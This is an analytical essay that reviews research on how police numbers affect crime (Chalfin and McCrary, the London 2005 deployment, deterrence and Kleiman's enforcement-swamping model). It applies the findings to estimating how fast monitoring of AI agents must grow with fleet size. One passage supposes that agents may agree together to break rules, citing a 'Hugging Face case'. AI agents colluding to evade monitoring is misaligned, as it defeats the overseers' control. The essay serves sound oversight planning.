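V is the variance of the real changes in police numbers and E is the variance of the errors. If E is four times V, a true elasticity of −0.5 will look like −0.1. Adding control variables makes the underestimate worse. Controls such as the state of the local economy explain some of the real changes, which reduces V, but they can't explain clerical mistakes, so E stays the same.

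Chalfin and McCrary addressed this by using a second count of police, from the Census Bureau's survey of city governments, which officials outside the police department usually fill in. They compared it with the FBI's count for 242 US cities from 1960 to 2010. If the errors in the two counts are independent, the comparison shows how much of the variation in each is real. When the FBI's figure grew by an extra 10%, the Census figure grew by only about 3.6% more on average, so about 36% of the variation in the FBI's yearly changes was real. The reverse comparison gave about 16% for the Census figures.

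With the FBI's count, the uncorrected elasticity for violent crime was −0.12, and dividing it by 0.36 corrects it to about −0.34. With the Census count, it was −0.058, and dividing it by 0.161 gives −0.36. The corrected figures are close, although the uncorrected ones differed by a factor of two. Chalfin and McCrary combined them into a single estimate for each type of crime. All their estimates relate the growth in a city's crime to the growth in its police the year before, controlling for population growth and for anything that affected all cities in the same state that year.

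| Crime | Elasticity | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murder | −0.67 | 0.24 | −1.13 to −0.20 |
| Robbery | −0.56 | 0.12 | −0.79 to −0.33 |
| Motor vehicle theft | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.54 to −0.15 |
| Rape | −0.26 | 0.22 | −0.68 to 0.17 |
| Burglary | −0.23 | 0.09 | −0.40 to −0.05 |
| Assault | −0.10 | 0.13 | −0.35 to 0.15 |
| Larceny | −0.08 | 0.07 | −0.21 to 0.05 |
| All violent crime | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.53 to −0.16 |
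| All property crime | −0.17 | 0.06 | −0.30 to −0.05 |
| All seven, weighted by cost to victims | −0.47 | 0.17 | −0.81 to −0.14 |

An earlier version, Chalfin and McCrary's *The Effect of Police on Crime* (2013), estimated the cost-weighted elasticity at roughly −0.5, so the result changed little before publication.

Murder, robbery and motor vehicle theft fall the most when police are added. They are also the three crimes that grew fastest with city size in the figures from Yang and colleagues. This may be a coincidence, since the comparison covers only seven crimes. If it isn't, extra police are most effective against the crimes that increase fastest as cities grow.

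#### What the correction leaves out

The method corrects for errors in counting police but not for reverse causality. Chalfin and McCrary give two reasons not to worry much about this. Their estimates barely changed when they controlled for the local economy, city spending and demographics. And if cities do hire police when crime is rising, the true elasticity must be further from zero than the one they report.

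*Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) provides a better check. It estimates the effect of police on homicide in 242 cities from 1981 to 2018, using two methods. One again uses the second count of police, and the other uses federal grants for hiring officers, which began in 1994. The timing of the grants should be unrelated to local crime once the analysis accounts for which cities applied, so the second method deals with reverse causality as well as counting errors. Both methods gave similar estimates, with one homicide prevented for every 10 to 17 extra officers. This suggests that reverse causality was the smaller problem, at least for year-to-year changes.

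The size of the effect is less settled. At the average murder rate and staffing in the 1960–2010 data, an elasticity of −0.67 implies one murder prevented for about every 25 officers, a much weaker effect. The estimate also depends on the period studied. When Chalfin and McCrary restricted their data to 1990–2001, the elasticity for violent crime was −0.83, close to the −0.99 that William Evans and Emily Owens found for those years using the federal grants. For 1970–2002, it was only −0.22.

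The estimates would also understate what police prevent if a larger force made people more willing to report offences, because recorded crime could rise while actual crime fell. *The effect of police force size on the reporting of nonphysical injury crime* (D'Alessio, Flexon and Stolzenberg, 2025) found no significant link between the size of the force and the reporting of violent crimes without physical injury in 220 US cities. However, Chalfin and McCrary cite British research that found more reporting where there were more police.

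### Whether the extra officers are worth their cost

Chalfin and McCrary's cost-weighted elasticity counts a murder as $7 million of harm and a larceny as $473. With these weights, the seven crimes cost $995 per resident in 2010, of which murder accounted for $693. Police cost $341 per resident. Hiring 1% more police therefore costs $3.41 per resident, while a 1% reduction in the cost of crime is worth $9.95, so the hiring pays for itself if it reduces the cost of crime by more than 0.34%. The estimated reduction is 0.47%, which is above that threshold.

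The article reports that each extra dollar spent on police saves victims $1.63, or $1.31 after subtracting the cost of imprisoning more offenders. Both figures look too high. The article's own formula and inputs give 0.47 × 995 / 341, or about $1.37, rather than $1.63. The $1.31 figure allows for about one year of imprisonment per extra officer, but the article also estimates that an officer's arrests lead to 1.64 convictions a year, with about a year served for each. Correcting both would lower the return to roughly $1. Even without these corrections, the confidence interval for the elasticity includes the break-even value of −0.34, so the evidence that police reduce crime is much stronger than the evidence that American cities should hire more of them.

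The calculation also depends heavily on the effect of police on murder, which is the rarest of the seven crimes and has one of the least precisely estimated elasticities. A company deciding how much to spend on monitors may face the same difficulty if most of its expected losses come from rare, very expensive incidents.

### Sudden changes in deployment

Studies of police redeployments avoid both the counting errors and most of the reverse causality. After suicide bombers attacked London's transport system on 7 July 2005, the Metropolitan Police concentrated officers in five central boroughs for six weeks. Officers worked overtime, so the other boroughs kept roughly the same police hours as before. Draca and colleagues found that, compared with the other boroughs and with the same weeks of the previous year, police hours per resident in the centre rose by about 34% and crime fell by about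 11%. Dividing the change in crime by the change in police hours gives an elasticity of −0.32. The published version of the study, Draca, Machin and Witt (2011), gives a range of −0.3 to −0.4, so 10% more police activity reduced crime by 3–4%.

The bombings also kept tourists away, led commuters to avoid the Underground, and made people more alert, which could also have reduced crime. These changes are less likely to explain the result because crime fell when the extra officers arrived and recovered when they left, so the other changes would have had to start and stop at the same times. The fall was also confined to violence, theft and robbery, which often happen in public places. Burglary and criminal damage, which are more common in residential areas or at night, didn't fall. When a separate effect was estimated for each week of the year, no other period had six consecutive weeks of significant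 reductions. Still, allowing each borough its own trend cut the estimated fall in crime by about half, so −0.32 is less certain than its small standard error implies.

Draca and colleagues also describe two earlier studies of police responses to terrorism. After an attack on the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the authorities posted guards at Jewish buildings. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts fell by about 75% near the protected buildings but didn't fall one or two blocks away. In Washington, Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok compared days of high terror alert with ordinary days. Chalfin and McCrary list the Washington elasticities as −0.84 for car theft and zero for violent crime. Neither pair had data on police numbers, so the Washington elasticities depend on a guess about how many more officers were on the streets on high-alert days.

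Local effects can be very large. *The Effect of Private Police on Crime* uses the boundary of a university's patrol area, where the number of patrols changes abruptly. The extra police reduced crime in adjacent blocks by 43–73%. But patrols on a few blocks can increase by a very large percentage, and some offenders may have gone elsewhere, so the result is weak evidence of what a larger force would do for a whole city.

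The newest estimate is less encouraging. In *The Value of Policing*, Holz, Jordan and colleagues (2026) used the work calendar of the Chicago police from 2010 to 2020. Each officer belongs to one of six groups, which work four days and then rest for two. The groups differ in size, so a district might have 164 officers scheduled on one day and 156 on another, for reasons unrelated to crime. An extra patrol officer had no detectable effect on crime. An extra tactical officer, who does riskier and more targeted work, prevented 0.0072 violent crimes per shift, or about one for every 140 shifts.

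Holz and colleagues value a tactical officer's yearly crime reduction at about $600,000, against a salary cost of about $150,000. But each extra tactical officer added 0.003 uses of force per shift, and people in their survey would accept about four more violent crimes to avoid one use of force. When this harm is included, the net benefit probably becomes a loss, although the researchers can't rule out a net effect of zero. Earlier cost-benefit studies had left out this harm.

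### The case that police numbers make no difference

*Conclusions from the history of research into the effects of police force size* (2016) reviewed 229 findings from 62 American studies. Only 36% of the findings showed a statistically significant reduction in crime when police numbers rose. The average effect was −0.030, with a confidence interval from −0.078 to 0.019. Lee, Eck and Corsaro concluded that adding officers does not reduce crime and that researchers should stop studying the question.

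Lee and colleagues' −0.030 can't be compared directly with an elasticity of −0.34 because the two are on different scales. Lee and colleagues used standardised coefficients, so their result means that when police numbers rise by one standard deviation, crime falls by 0.03 standard deviations. In Chalfin and McCrary's data, the standard deviation of yearly growth is 5.8% for police and 16.2% for violent crime. Their uncorrected elasticity of −0.12 is therefore equivalent to a standardised coefficient of about −0.04 (−0.12 × 5.8 / 16.2), well inside Lee and colleagues' interval. If most of the 62 studies had the same counting errors, the review would have found an average close to zero even if the true elasticity was −0.34, because averaging studies reduces random error but not a bias they share.

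This conversion is rough because the studies measured police and crime in different ways. Lee and colleagues found that studies with more advanced statistical methods didn't get reliably different results, which counts against the explanation. But for the most common of those methods, the margin of error on that comparison was about ±0.3, ten times the average effect.

Their explanation for the weak results also weakens their conclusion. Among cities with over 100,000 people, police numbers per resident hardly changed between 1990 and 2010, which makes the effect of adding police difficult to measure. In the University of Cincinnati's *To Hire or Not to Hire* (2016), Nicholas Corsaro says, "Cities cannot afford to hire enough police to make a difference." His claim is about budgets and leaves open how much a larger increase would achieve.

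Lee and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that police strategy matters more than the number of officers. Reviews of specific strategies, such as concentrating patrols where crime is most frequent, found much larger effects than reviews of force size did. The Chicago study fits this claim, since the type of officer mattered more than adding another one.

An elasticity of about −0.3 seems a reasonable central estimate for total crime, because the corrected American figures and the London deployment roughly agree. Values from about −0.1 to −0.8 are plausible, depending on the type of crime and the period.

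### How police prevent crime

Police can reduce crime in at least three ways. Deterrence means people decide not to offend because they expect to be caught or punished. Incapacitation means locking up offenders so they can't commit crimes outside prison. Interruption means an officer stops a crime that is about to happen or already under way.

An elasticity based on a city's yearly crime figures combines all three effects. If a city hires 100 officers and has 50 fewer robberies the next year, the data don't show whether the would-be robbers stayed home, were already in jail, or ran away when a patrol car appeared.

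Arrest records help to separate incapacitation from the other ways police reduce crime. If police reduced crime mainly by locking people up, a larger force should make more arrests for serious crimes. Chalfin and colleagues found that larger forces made fewer, presumably because there were fewer serious crimes to make arrests for. This is good evidence that incapacitation isn't the main way police reduce crime, but it doesn't rule it out. A larger force might arrest fewer people for serious crimes but catch more of the most active offenders, and each additional officer also made 7 to 22 more arrests for minor offences such as drug possession.

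Vital City's *Can policing prevent crime?* describes a study that separates arrests from police presence more directly. After an officer dies on duty, colleagues make far fewer arrests for a while, though the force stays about the same size. Reported crime didn't noticeably change during these periods across more than 2,000 American municipalities. This suggests that many routine arrests prevent little crime in the short run, but arrests for robbery might still be important even if making fewer arrests for shoplifting or drunkenness has little effect.

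The London results are also evidence against incapacitation. People arrested during the six weeks and sent to prison would have stayed there after the extra officers left, so crime should have remained somewhat lower. Instead, the effect ended with the deployment. Visible officers must have deterred offenders or interrupted them, but it's impossible to tell which from the London data, because both effects begin when officers arrive and end when they leave.

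The Chicago data may partly separate deterrence from what officers do on the spot. A potential offender is unlikely to know whether 156 or 164 officers are on duty, so small differences in the schedule should have little effect on anyone's expectations. Any effect of those differences on crime would mostly come from what officers do on the spot. If so, the failure to find an effect for patrol officers means that one more of them rarely interrupts a violent crime. The patrol force as a whole could still have a large deterrent effect.

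None of these studies measures interruption on its own. This is a serious gap for anyone using them to plan AI oversight, because a monitor can interrupt a forbidden action by blocking it before it takes effect, whether or not the agent expected to be caught.

### Short periods and small changes

McCrary notes that studies based on yearly changes measure the short-run elasticity, and that measuring the long-run one requires much stronger assumptions. Over many years, a city with high crime can build up a larger force, so reverse causality becomes a problem again. The long-run effect of police could be larger than the short-run effect if offenders take time to notice that the risk of arrest has risen. It could also be smaller if they learn where patrols go and avoid them.

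The natural experiments don't fill this gap. The College of Policing's *The impact of police numbers on crime rates* points out that many of them involve large, brief changes in unusual circumstances, such as strikes and terrorist attacks. Londoners in July 2005 almost certainly noticed the extra officers, and offenders had only six weeks to adapt. A permanent increase of the same size might have had a different effect.

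Ordinary hiring also changes the size of a city's police force by only a few per cent in a typical year, and part of that recorded change is error. Even the exceptional London deployment added only about a third to police hours. An elasticity of −0.3 may predict quite well what happens when a force grows by 5%, but nobody has observed a city multiply its police by ten. The elasticity may move towards zero long before a tenfold increase if each extra officer prevents less than the one before.

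## Checking whether returns to enforcement diminish

Even if the elasticity stays the same however many officers a city hires, each new officer prevents fewer crimes than the one before. The number prevented by one more officer is:

crimes prevented = e × (crimes / officers)

Here e is the elasticity without its minus sign. In a city with 10,000 crimes a year, 1,000 officers and an e of 0.5, the next officer prevents about 5 crimes a year. If the city quadruples its force and nothing else changes, crime halves, because 4^−0.5 is 0.5. With 5,000 crimes and 4,000 officers, the next officer prevents about 0.6 crimes a year, an eighth as many as before, for the same salary. With an e of 0.3, close to the central estimate from police studies, the next officer prevents 3 crimes a year at the start, 0.5 after a fourfold increase in the force and 0.15 after a tenfold one.

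In the formula, the number of crimes one more officer prevents depends on the number of crimes per officer, not on the size of the city. For a given e, one more officer prevents as many crimes in a city with 100,000 crimes and 10,000 officers as in one with 10,000 crimes and 1,000 officers. Diminishing returns are therefore a bigger problem for a company trying to lower its incident rate than for one whose monitors and incidents grow in proportion.

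All of this assumes that e stays constant. If e also falls as officers are added, returns diminish faster than the formula implies.

### Evidence at different staffing levels

The evidence on whether e changes is indirect. The most extreme case is Denmark in September 1944, when the German occupiers arrested the entire police force. Nagin's *Deterrence* reports that street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud was less affected. A constant elasticity can't describe this, because it implies that crime becomes infinite as the number of officers approaches zero. So e must shrink when staffing is very low.

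If ordinary police forces were already so large that extra officers made no difference, losing some officers would do little harm. Nagin cites studies of the Cincinnati police and of the state police in New Jersey and Oregon, all of which found that crime rose substantially when police presence and activity fell. The Cincinnati case is hard to interpret because officers reduced their activity after a police shooting had caused a riot, and the loss of trust could have raised crime by itself. Still, the three studies together make it unlikely that American forces are generally so large that extra officers make no difference.

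*Nonlinear Dynamics of Crime and Violence in Urban Settings* (2012) compared 5,660 US cities between 2005 and 2009 and found that larger cities needed a higher proportion of officers to keep crime steadily low. This kind of comparison can't show whether that is because each officer achieves less in a large city or just because large cities have more crime per head.

### Patrols at crime hot spots

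One reason to expect e to fall is that crime clusters in a few places. Nagin cites a study of Minneapolis in which 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. On average, each of those places produced about 32 times as many calls as a place elsewhere. If a patrol cuts crime by the same percentage wherever it goes, and a force covers the worst places first, each patrol it sends to the rest will prevent about a thirtieth as much crime.

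The order matters because a force that spreads its patrols evenly wastes most of them from the start. In the 1970s, an experiment in Kansas City increased random patrols and found no evidence that crime fell, although its design had weaknesses. Patrols aimed at hot spots have done better. *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (Nagin, Solow and Lum, 2015) cites a review of 25 tests, of which 20 found significant reductions in crime without evidence that it moved to neighbouring places.

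The best evidence on how the amount of patrol affects crime comes from a randomised experiment by Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd. They roughly doubled patrols at some hot spots, and total crime calls fell by 6–13% relative to the other hot spots. That is an elasticity between −0.09 and −0.20, weaker than the figure of about −0.3 estimated from smaller changes in police numbers. The difference is consistent with a falling e, but the estimates aren't directly comparable, because calls aren't the same as crimes and patrol is only part of what police do. The experiment also compared only two levels of patrol, so it can't show what a further doubling would have achieved.

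### Being present and catching offenders afterwards

Nagin and colleagues distinguish two jobs that police do. As "sentinels", they prevent crimes by being there. For example, a robber waiting in an alley beside a cheque-cashing shop sees an officer on foot and leaves, so there is no crime and no arrest. As "apprehension agents", police respond after a crime and try to catch whoever did it.

Most of the evidence that police deter crime concerns the sentinel job. Studies of faster responses to emergency calls did not find that police caught more offenders, probably because most people call well after the offender has left. Better investigations also seem to add little, since police solve most crimes by catching someone at the scene or relying on an eyewitness. The two jobs still depend on each other, because an officer who never arrested anyone would soon stop deterring crime.

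Nagin and colleagues modeled how police presence prevents crime. In their model, every criminal opportunity carries some risk of arrest, and offenders take any opportunity whose risk is below their personal limit. In their main example, the limit is 40% for everyone and the share of opportunities with a risk below p is p^3, so offenders take 0.4^3, or 6.4%, of all opportunities. If police raise the risk of every opportunity between 30% and 40% to above 40%, offenders take only those below 30%, which make up 0.3^3, or 2.7%, of the total, so crime falls by more than half.

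If police instead raise the risk at some target from 10% to 30%, offenders still commit crimes there, so the extra enforcement produces more arrests but prevents no crime. When all offenders have the same limit, enforcement at a target deters no one until the risk passes that limit, and then it deters everyone. When their limits differ, each increase in risk deters a few more of them. The more the limits vary, the more patrol it takes to stop all crime at a place.

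The example also shows why the share of crimes police solve is a bad measure of how well they prevent crime. In the successful case, that share falls from 30% to 22.5%, because the crimes that remain are the hardest to solve. Likewise, if a company's monitors catch a smaller share of incidents than last year, the monitors may have gotten worse, or the company may have eliminated the incidents that were easy to catch.

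Nagin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers probably can't estimate the model's parameters from data, so the model is a way of reasoning about enforcement rather than evidence about its effects. Justin Pickett and Sean Roche published a critique of it. *Police and Crime*, Blomberg's introduction to that debate, notes that some studies contradict the view that police affect crime at all.

### Certainty and severity

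The clearest evidence of diminishing returns concerns the length of prison sentences. In a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), Chalfin and McCrary found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less evidence that it responds to harsher sentences. Durlauf and Nagin reached broadly the same view.

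Nagin's later review, *Deterrence*, relies on five studies of the threat of prison. Three found no effect of harsher punishment on crime. Of those three, one examined longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, and two examined the tougher penalties that young Americans face once they are legally adults. In one of those two, young men expected a chance of jail for car theft about 5 percentage points higher as adults, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

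The fourth study looked at California's "three strikes" law. People with two strikes, who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, were arrested about 20% less often than similar people with one strike, but the study estimated that the extra imprisonment cost far more than the benefit was worth. The fifth was a randomised trial with people who owed court fines. It found that the threat of a short but nearly certain jail term was a powerful incentive to pay.

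So the first few days of punishment seem to matter a great deal, and the twentieth year hardly at all. Nagin attributes this partly to the harm an arrest does whatever the sentence, such as shame and the loss of a job.

The returns to raising the chance of being caught may not diminish in the same way. The studies of sentences provide little evidence about what happens when that chance rises from 10% to 50%, which is closer to the effect of adding monitors. The finding gives a company reason to spend on detecting more incidents rather than respond more harshly to the few it detects, provided that its agents respond to consequences at all.

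### When incidents swamp enforcement

Returns to enforcement can rise as well as fall. When enforcement is swamped, meaning there are so many incidents that each one is unlikely to be dealt with, a small increase in enforcement may achieve nothing while a large one solves the problem.

Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer set out the theory in a 2009 paper, *The Dynamics of Deterrence*. Kleiman explains it with a two-person game in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009). Al and Bob must each decide whether to follow a rule. Following it costs $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If only one of them breaks the rule, he will certainly pay $15, so he would do better to comply. If both break it, each has a 50% chance of being punished and pays $7.50 on average, which is less than the cost of complying. Al chooses first and knows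 that Bob will follow his lead, so he breaks the rule, and every round has two violations and one punishment.

Doubling the authorities' capacity would fix this, because both men would face certain punishment for breaking the rule. Both would comply, and nobody would be punished. But the authorities can get the same result without adding capacity by announcing that if both men break the rule, they will punish Al. Al then complies, which leaves Bob as the only possible violator, so he complies too.

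#### A larger example

Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, gives an example of 1,000 commuters who can each pay $10 to park legally or park illegally and risk a $30 ticket. One ticket-writer can issue 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, the chance of a ticket is 10% and the expected cost is $3, so nobody has a reason to start paying for parking. If everyone parks legally, the first person to break the rule is certain to pay $30, so nobody has a reason to break it. Either state can therefore last indefinitely with the same ticket-writer. The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers, where a one-in-three chance of a $30 ticket has an expected cost of $10, the same as parking legally.

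Suppose the lot is stuck in the bad state and the city adds ticket-writers. With 200 tickets a day, the expected cost of parking illegally is $6, and with 300 it is $9. Both are below the $10 cost of parking legally, so tripling enforcement from 100 tickets a day to 300 triples the fines but prevents no violations. Once capacity passes 333 tickets a day, parking illegally costs more than parking legally. Commuters begin to switch, which raises the risk for those who still park illegally, and eventually everyone parks legally. The city can then send the extra ticket-writers elsewhere, because one is enough to keep the lot in the good state.

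Concentrating enforcement again reduces the resources needed. If the single ticket-writer always starts at the front of the lot, the 100 cars nearest the front are certain to get tickets. Once their drivers learn to park legally, the ticket-writer can also cover the next few rows, and so on until enforcement is certain throughout the lot.

A lot with 250 commuters can't get stuck in the bad state, because even if everyone parked illegally, 100 tickets would give each commuter a 40% chance of a $30 fine, or $12 on average. If the lot grows to 1,000 commuters with the same ticket-writer, it can get stuck, but only if 300 people break the rule on the same day. At 10,000 commuters, 300 violators are still enough, but they are now only 3% of commuters. Keeping one ticket-writer for every 250 commuters removes the danger at any size. Swamping is therefore an argument for the proportional rule,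 as long as the initial ratio is high enough.

Kleiman admits that even a parking lot in the good state is vulnerable if the commuters agree to break the rule together, but he thinks this is unlikely unless they hold a meeting. Agents may be able to agree to break a rule more easily than commuters can, as the Hugging Face case suggests.

#### Doubts about the mechanism

The model requires offenders to know roughly what risk they face. Tyler (2025) emphasises in *Perceptual Deterrence* that people respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Kleiman's remedy is to announce the crackdown and make it heavy enough to notice. A commuter who normally has a 10% chance of a ticket each day will think little of getting one, but would get tickets on two consecutive days only 1% of the time, so a second ticket strongly suggests that the risk has changed.

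Concentrating enforcement may also move offenders around. *To catch a thief* (Bandyopadhyay, Cabrales and Das, 2026) models offenders who choose where to commit crime, and finds that a fixed police budget does the most good when policing is proportional to the value of the criminal opportunities in each active area. Under this rule, two active areas with equally valuable opportunities get equal policing. Kleiman's method favours one of them for a while and relies on it needing less policing later, so it will work badly if offenders go elsewhere and come back when the police move on.

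A threshold can also arise because offenders adapt. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect a firm's harmful conduct. The firm can respond to a penalty by redesigning the conduct, which the regulator then has to detect again. Below a certain level of investment, better monitoring can give the regulator more cases to handle without reducing total harm, because the firm keeps redesigning. Above that level, the firm gives up after it is first caught. If AI makes redesigning cheaper for the firm, the threshold rises.

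### Trials of concentrated enforcement

Kleiman cites Hawaii's HOPE probation programme as evidence that the principle can work. Judge Steven Alm started it in Honolulu in 2004 with a few dozen probationers. Under ordinary probation, people could fail many drug tests without consequence and then face years in prison. Under HOPE, the judge warned them that every violation would lead to a few days in jail almost immediately. Because the first group was small, the court had the resources to carry out this threat, and the programme expanded as the early participants stopped breaking the rules.

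Angela Hawken and Kleiman evaluated HOPE in a randomised trial with 493 probationers. After a year, 21% of the HOPE group had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. For drug use, the figures were 13% and 46%.

A later trial randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to a version of HOPE or to ordinary probation. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported in 2016 that the program did not significantly reduce arrests overall. Because this trial had a larger sample and four sites, it is a better guide than the Hawaiian one to what other places should expect. Honolulu may have had an unusually persuasive judge or unusually lax ordinary probation.

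Both trials compared individuals under two kinds of supervision, so they measure whether swift and certain punishment changes behaviour but don't directly test swamping. To test for a tipping point, researchers would need to vary enforcement across whole groups and see whether behaviour stayed better after the extra enforcement ended. The London deployment after the 2005 bombings came close to such a test, and crime returned to its previous level as soon as the extra officers left. Either enforcement in central London was not swamped to begin with, or six weeks with a third more policing was too little to change that.

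Other programmes that concentrate enforcement have a mixed record. Vital City describes a study in which gun violence around New York's public housing fell by nearly a third after coordinated arrests of gang members, though locking up the most violent people could explain that without any tipping. Kleiman's other example, a crackdown on drug markets in High Point, North Carolina, at first appeared to have very large effects, but Nagin reports that later assessments found far smaller ones. Swamping is clearly possible in theory, but the evidence that crime usually behaves this way is much weaker.

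### Three shapes to plan for

A company deciding how much oversight to add should consider at least three ways incidents might respond. In the table, each case starts at 10,000 incidents a year. The first column of results assumes a constant elasticity of −0.5. The second assumes that oversight cannot remove 4,000 of the incidents, and that the other 6,000 fall fast enough to make the overall elasticity −0.5 at the start. The third assumes a threshold, as in the parking lot, at about 3.3 times the present level of oversight.

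| Oversight, as a multiple of today's | Constant elasticity | Floor of 4,000 | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.05 | 9,759 | 9,761 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 7,071 | 7,367 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 5,890 | 0 |
| 10 | 3,162 | 4,881 | 0 |

A constant elasticity is a reasonable default for small changes, but it becomes less reliable the further a company moves from its current ratio of monitors to incidents.

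A floor is likely wherever monitors can't reach some incidents, as was probably the case with burglary during the London deployment. With a floor, the elasticity in the table shrinks from −0.5 at the start to −0.15 after a tenfold increase in oversight. But a 5% increase gives almost the same result with or without a floor. Police forces usually change by about that much in a year, so studies of ordinary hiring could easily miss a floor that matters a great deal at ten times the staffing. A company that reaches a floor needs a different kind of monitor, because adding more of the same kind won't help.

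A threshold would rarely be as sharp as the one in the table, because some offenders will respond earlier than others. It can still mislead anyone who raises oversight a little at a time. A company might double its monitoring, see no improvement and conclude that monitoring doesn't work, when incidents would fall sharply at a much higher level of monitoring. Kleiman warns of a similar mistake, which is to judge a crackdown too early. It can look like a failure in its first weeks, when punishments have risen but offenders haven't yet noticed that the risk has changed.

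## Calculating how fast monitors must grow

A planner can combine the growth of incidents and the effect of monitoring in one formula:

incidents = a × N^c × M^(−e)

Here N is the number of agents and M is the number of monitors, assuming all monitors are equally good. The exponent c describes how incidents would grow if a company added agents but no monitors. The elasticity e is again written without its minus sign, and a is a constant. The formula assumes that c and e are the same at every size, which simplifies the algebra but is doubtful in practice.

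### From a goal to a growth rate

Suppose c is 1.5, e is 0.5 and a company wants to keep its incident rate constant while its fleet grows tenfold. Without more monitors, incidents would rise by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. At a constant rate, they can rise only by a factor of 10, so the extra monitors must cut them to about a third of what they would otherwise be. With an e of 0.5, that takes ten times as many monitors.

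In general, incidents per agent are a × N^(c−1) × M^(−e). To keep this rate constant, monitors must grow as N^((c−1)/e). The proportional rule is right when c equals 1 + e, as it does in this example. If c is lower, the rule gives the company more monitors than it needs, and if c is higher, too few.

To keep the total number of incidents constant, the number of monitors must grow as N^(c/e). In the same example, undoing the whole 32-fold increase takes 1,000 times as many monitors. Keeping the chance of a catastrophe low requires about the same growth.

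The exponents for the two goals always differ by 1/e. The less each extra monitor achieves, the more additional monitors are needed to hold the total steady rather than just the rate.

### Recovering the exponent from city data

Bettencourt and colleagues found an exponent of 1.16 for serious crime in American cities, and Chalfin and McCrary estimated an elasticity close to 0.5 after weighting crimes by their cost. If c were 1.16 and e were 0.5, keeping the rate constant would require monitors to grow as N^0.32, or only about twice the monitors for ten times the agents.

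This answer is too low by a factor of about ten, because the 1.16 already includes the effect of the extra police in larger cities. The earlier formula b = c − e × p, where b is the exponent measured across cities and police numbers grow as N^p, can be rearranged to c = b + e × p. Putting this into the two results gives:

exponent for a constant rate = p + (b − 1)/e

exponent for a constant total = p + b/e

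If a company expanded its monitoring in proportion to N^p, as cities do with their police, its incident rate would rise in proportion to N^(b−1), as crime per head does. Adding (b − 1)/e to the exponent p would cancel this rise.

A planner can estimate p from police staffing by city size. *Local Police Departments Personnel, 2020* (Goodison, 2022) reports staffing at the end of 2020 from a US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey. Towns with fewer than 2,500 people had 3.8 officers per 1,000 residents, cities with 50,000 to 249,999 people had 1.6, and cities with a million or more had 3.0. The rate is probably high in tiny towns because a police force has a minimum size. Keeping one officer on duty around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, however few residents there are.

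No single p fits this U shape. A straight line fitted on logarithmic scales to all nine of the survey's size groups gives a p of about 0.96, but only because the fall among small towns cancels out the rise among large cities. For the five groups above 50,000 residents, p is about 1.2. That estimate depends heavily on the 15 departments in the largest cities, whose average has a standard error of 0.46. If the true average were two standard errors lower, p would be about 1.1.

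Bettencourt and colleagues studied metropolitan areas, which include suburbs with fewer officers per head than the largest central cities. For metropolitan areas, p is probably between 1 and 1.2.

Staffing has changed since the survey. According to jasher's *New FBI Data Shows Large Police Departments Are Growing Again*, the 15 largest forces were nearly 10% smaller in 2025 than in 2019, while smaller agencies had generally grown. Cutting the largest group's staffing by 10% lowers p by only about 0.03.

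The calculations below use p = 1. Using p = 1.2 would add 0.2 to every exponent based on comparisons between cities, so a tenfold larger fleet would need about 1.6 times as many monitors as it would with p = 1.

The correction also assumes that an officer achieves as much in a large city as in a small one. This may be wrong, because Glaeser and Sacerdote found that offenders in large cities are less likely to be arrested. If it is wrong, the correction makes c too high.

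### What ten times the agents would require

If b is 1.16, p is 1 and e is 0.5, then c is 1.66. To keep the incident rate constant, monitors would have to grow as N^1.32, or about 21 times as many monitors for ten times the agents. A company with 10 monitors for 1,000 agents would need about 209 for 10,000 agents, which is one for every 48 agents instead of one for every 100. To keep the total number of incidents constant, monitors would have to grow as N^3.32. The same company would then need about 2,100 times as many monitors, or about two for every agent.

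The elasticity is very uncertain. Chalfin and McCrary's 95% interval for the cost-weighted figure runs from 0.14 to 0.81. Keeping the rate constant would take 139 times today's number of monitors at the low end of that interval and 16 times at the high end.

That elasticity also gives extra weight to costly crimes, while the 1.16 exponent doesn't, so it is better to pair exponents and elasticities for the same type of crime. Chang and colleagues cite later work by Bettencourt that found average exponents of 1.32 for violent crime and 1.16 for property crime in US cities with more than 100,000 people from 1995 to 2010. Chalfin and McCrary's elasticities are 0.34 for violent crime and 0.17 for property crime.

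Both pairs imply that monitors must grow as N^1.94 to hold the rate steady, so ten times the agents would need 87 times the monitors. The two results match by coincidence. Compared with property crime, violent crime per head rises twice as steeply with city size and also responds twice as strongly to police.

| Estimates used | b | e | c | Monitors for a constant rate | Monitors for a constant total |
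| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious crime, cost-weighted elasticity | 1.16 | 0.5 | 1.66 | N^1.32 (21 times) | N^3.32 (2,100 times) |
| Serious crime, central elasticity for total crime | 1.16 | 0.3 | 1.46 | N^1.53 (34 times) | N^4.87 (74,000 times) |
| Violent crime | 1.32 | 0.34 | 1.66 | N^1.94 (87 times) | N^4.88 (76,000 times) |
| Property crime | 1.16 | 0.17 | 1.33 | N^1.94 (87 times) | N^7.82 (67 million times) |
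| Violent crime, 50 largest cities | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | N^0.82 (6.7 times) | N^3.76 (5,800 times) |
| Growth within cities, police fixed | not needed | 0.5 | 1.00 | N^0 (no increase) | N^2 (100 times) |

The figures in brackets are for ten times the agents.

Among the 50 largest cities, violent crime grows slightly more slowly than population, so the proportional rule would result in more monitors than necessary. But police numbers grow faster than population among cities of that size. With p = 1.2, the requirement rises from 6.7 times to about 11 times, which is close to proportional.

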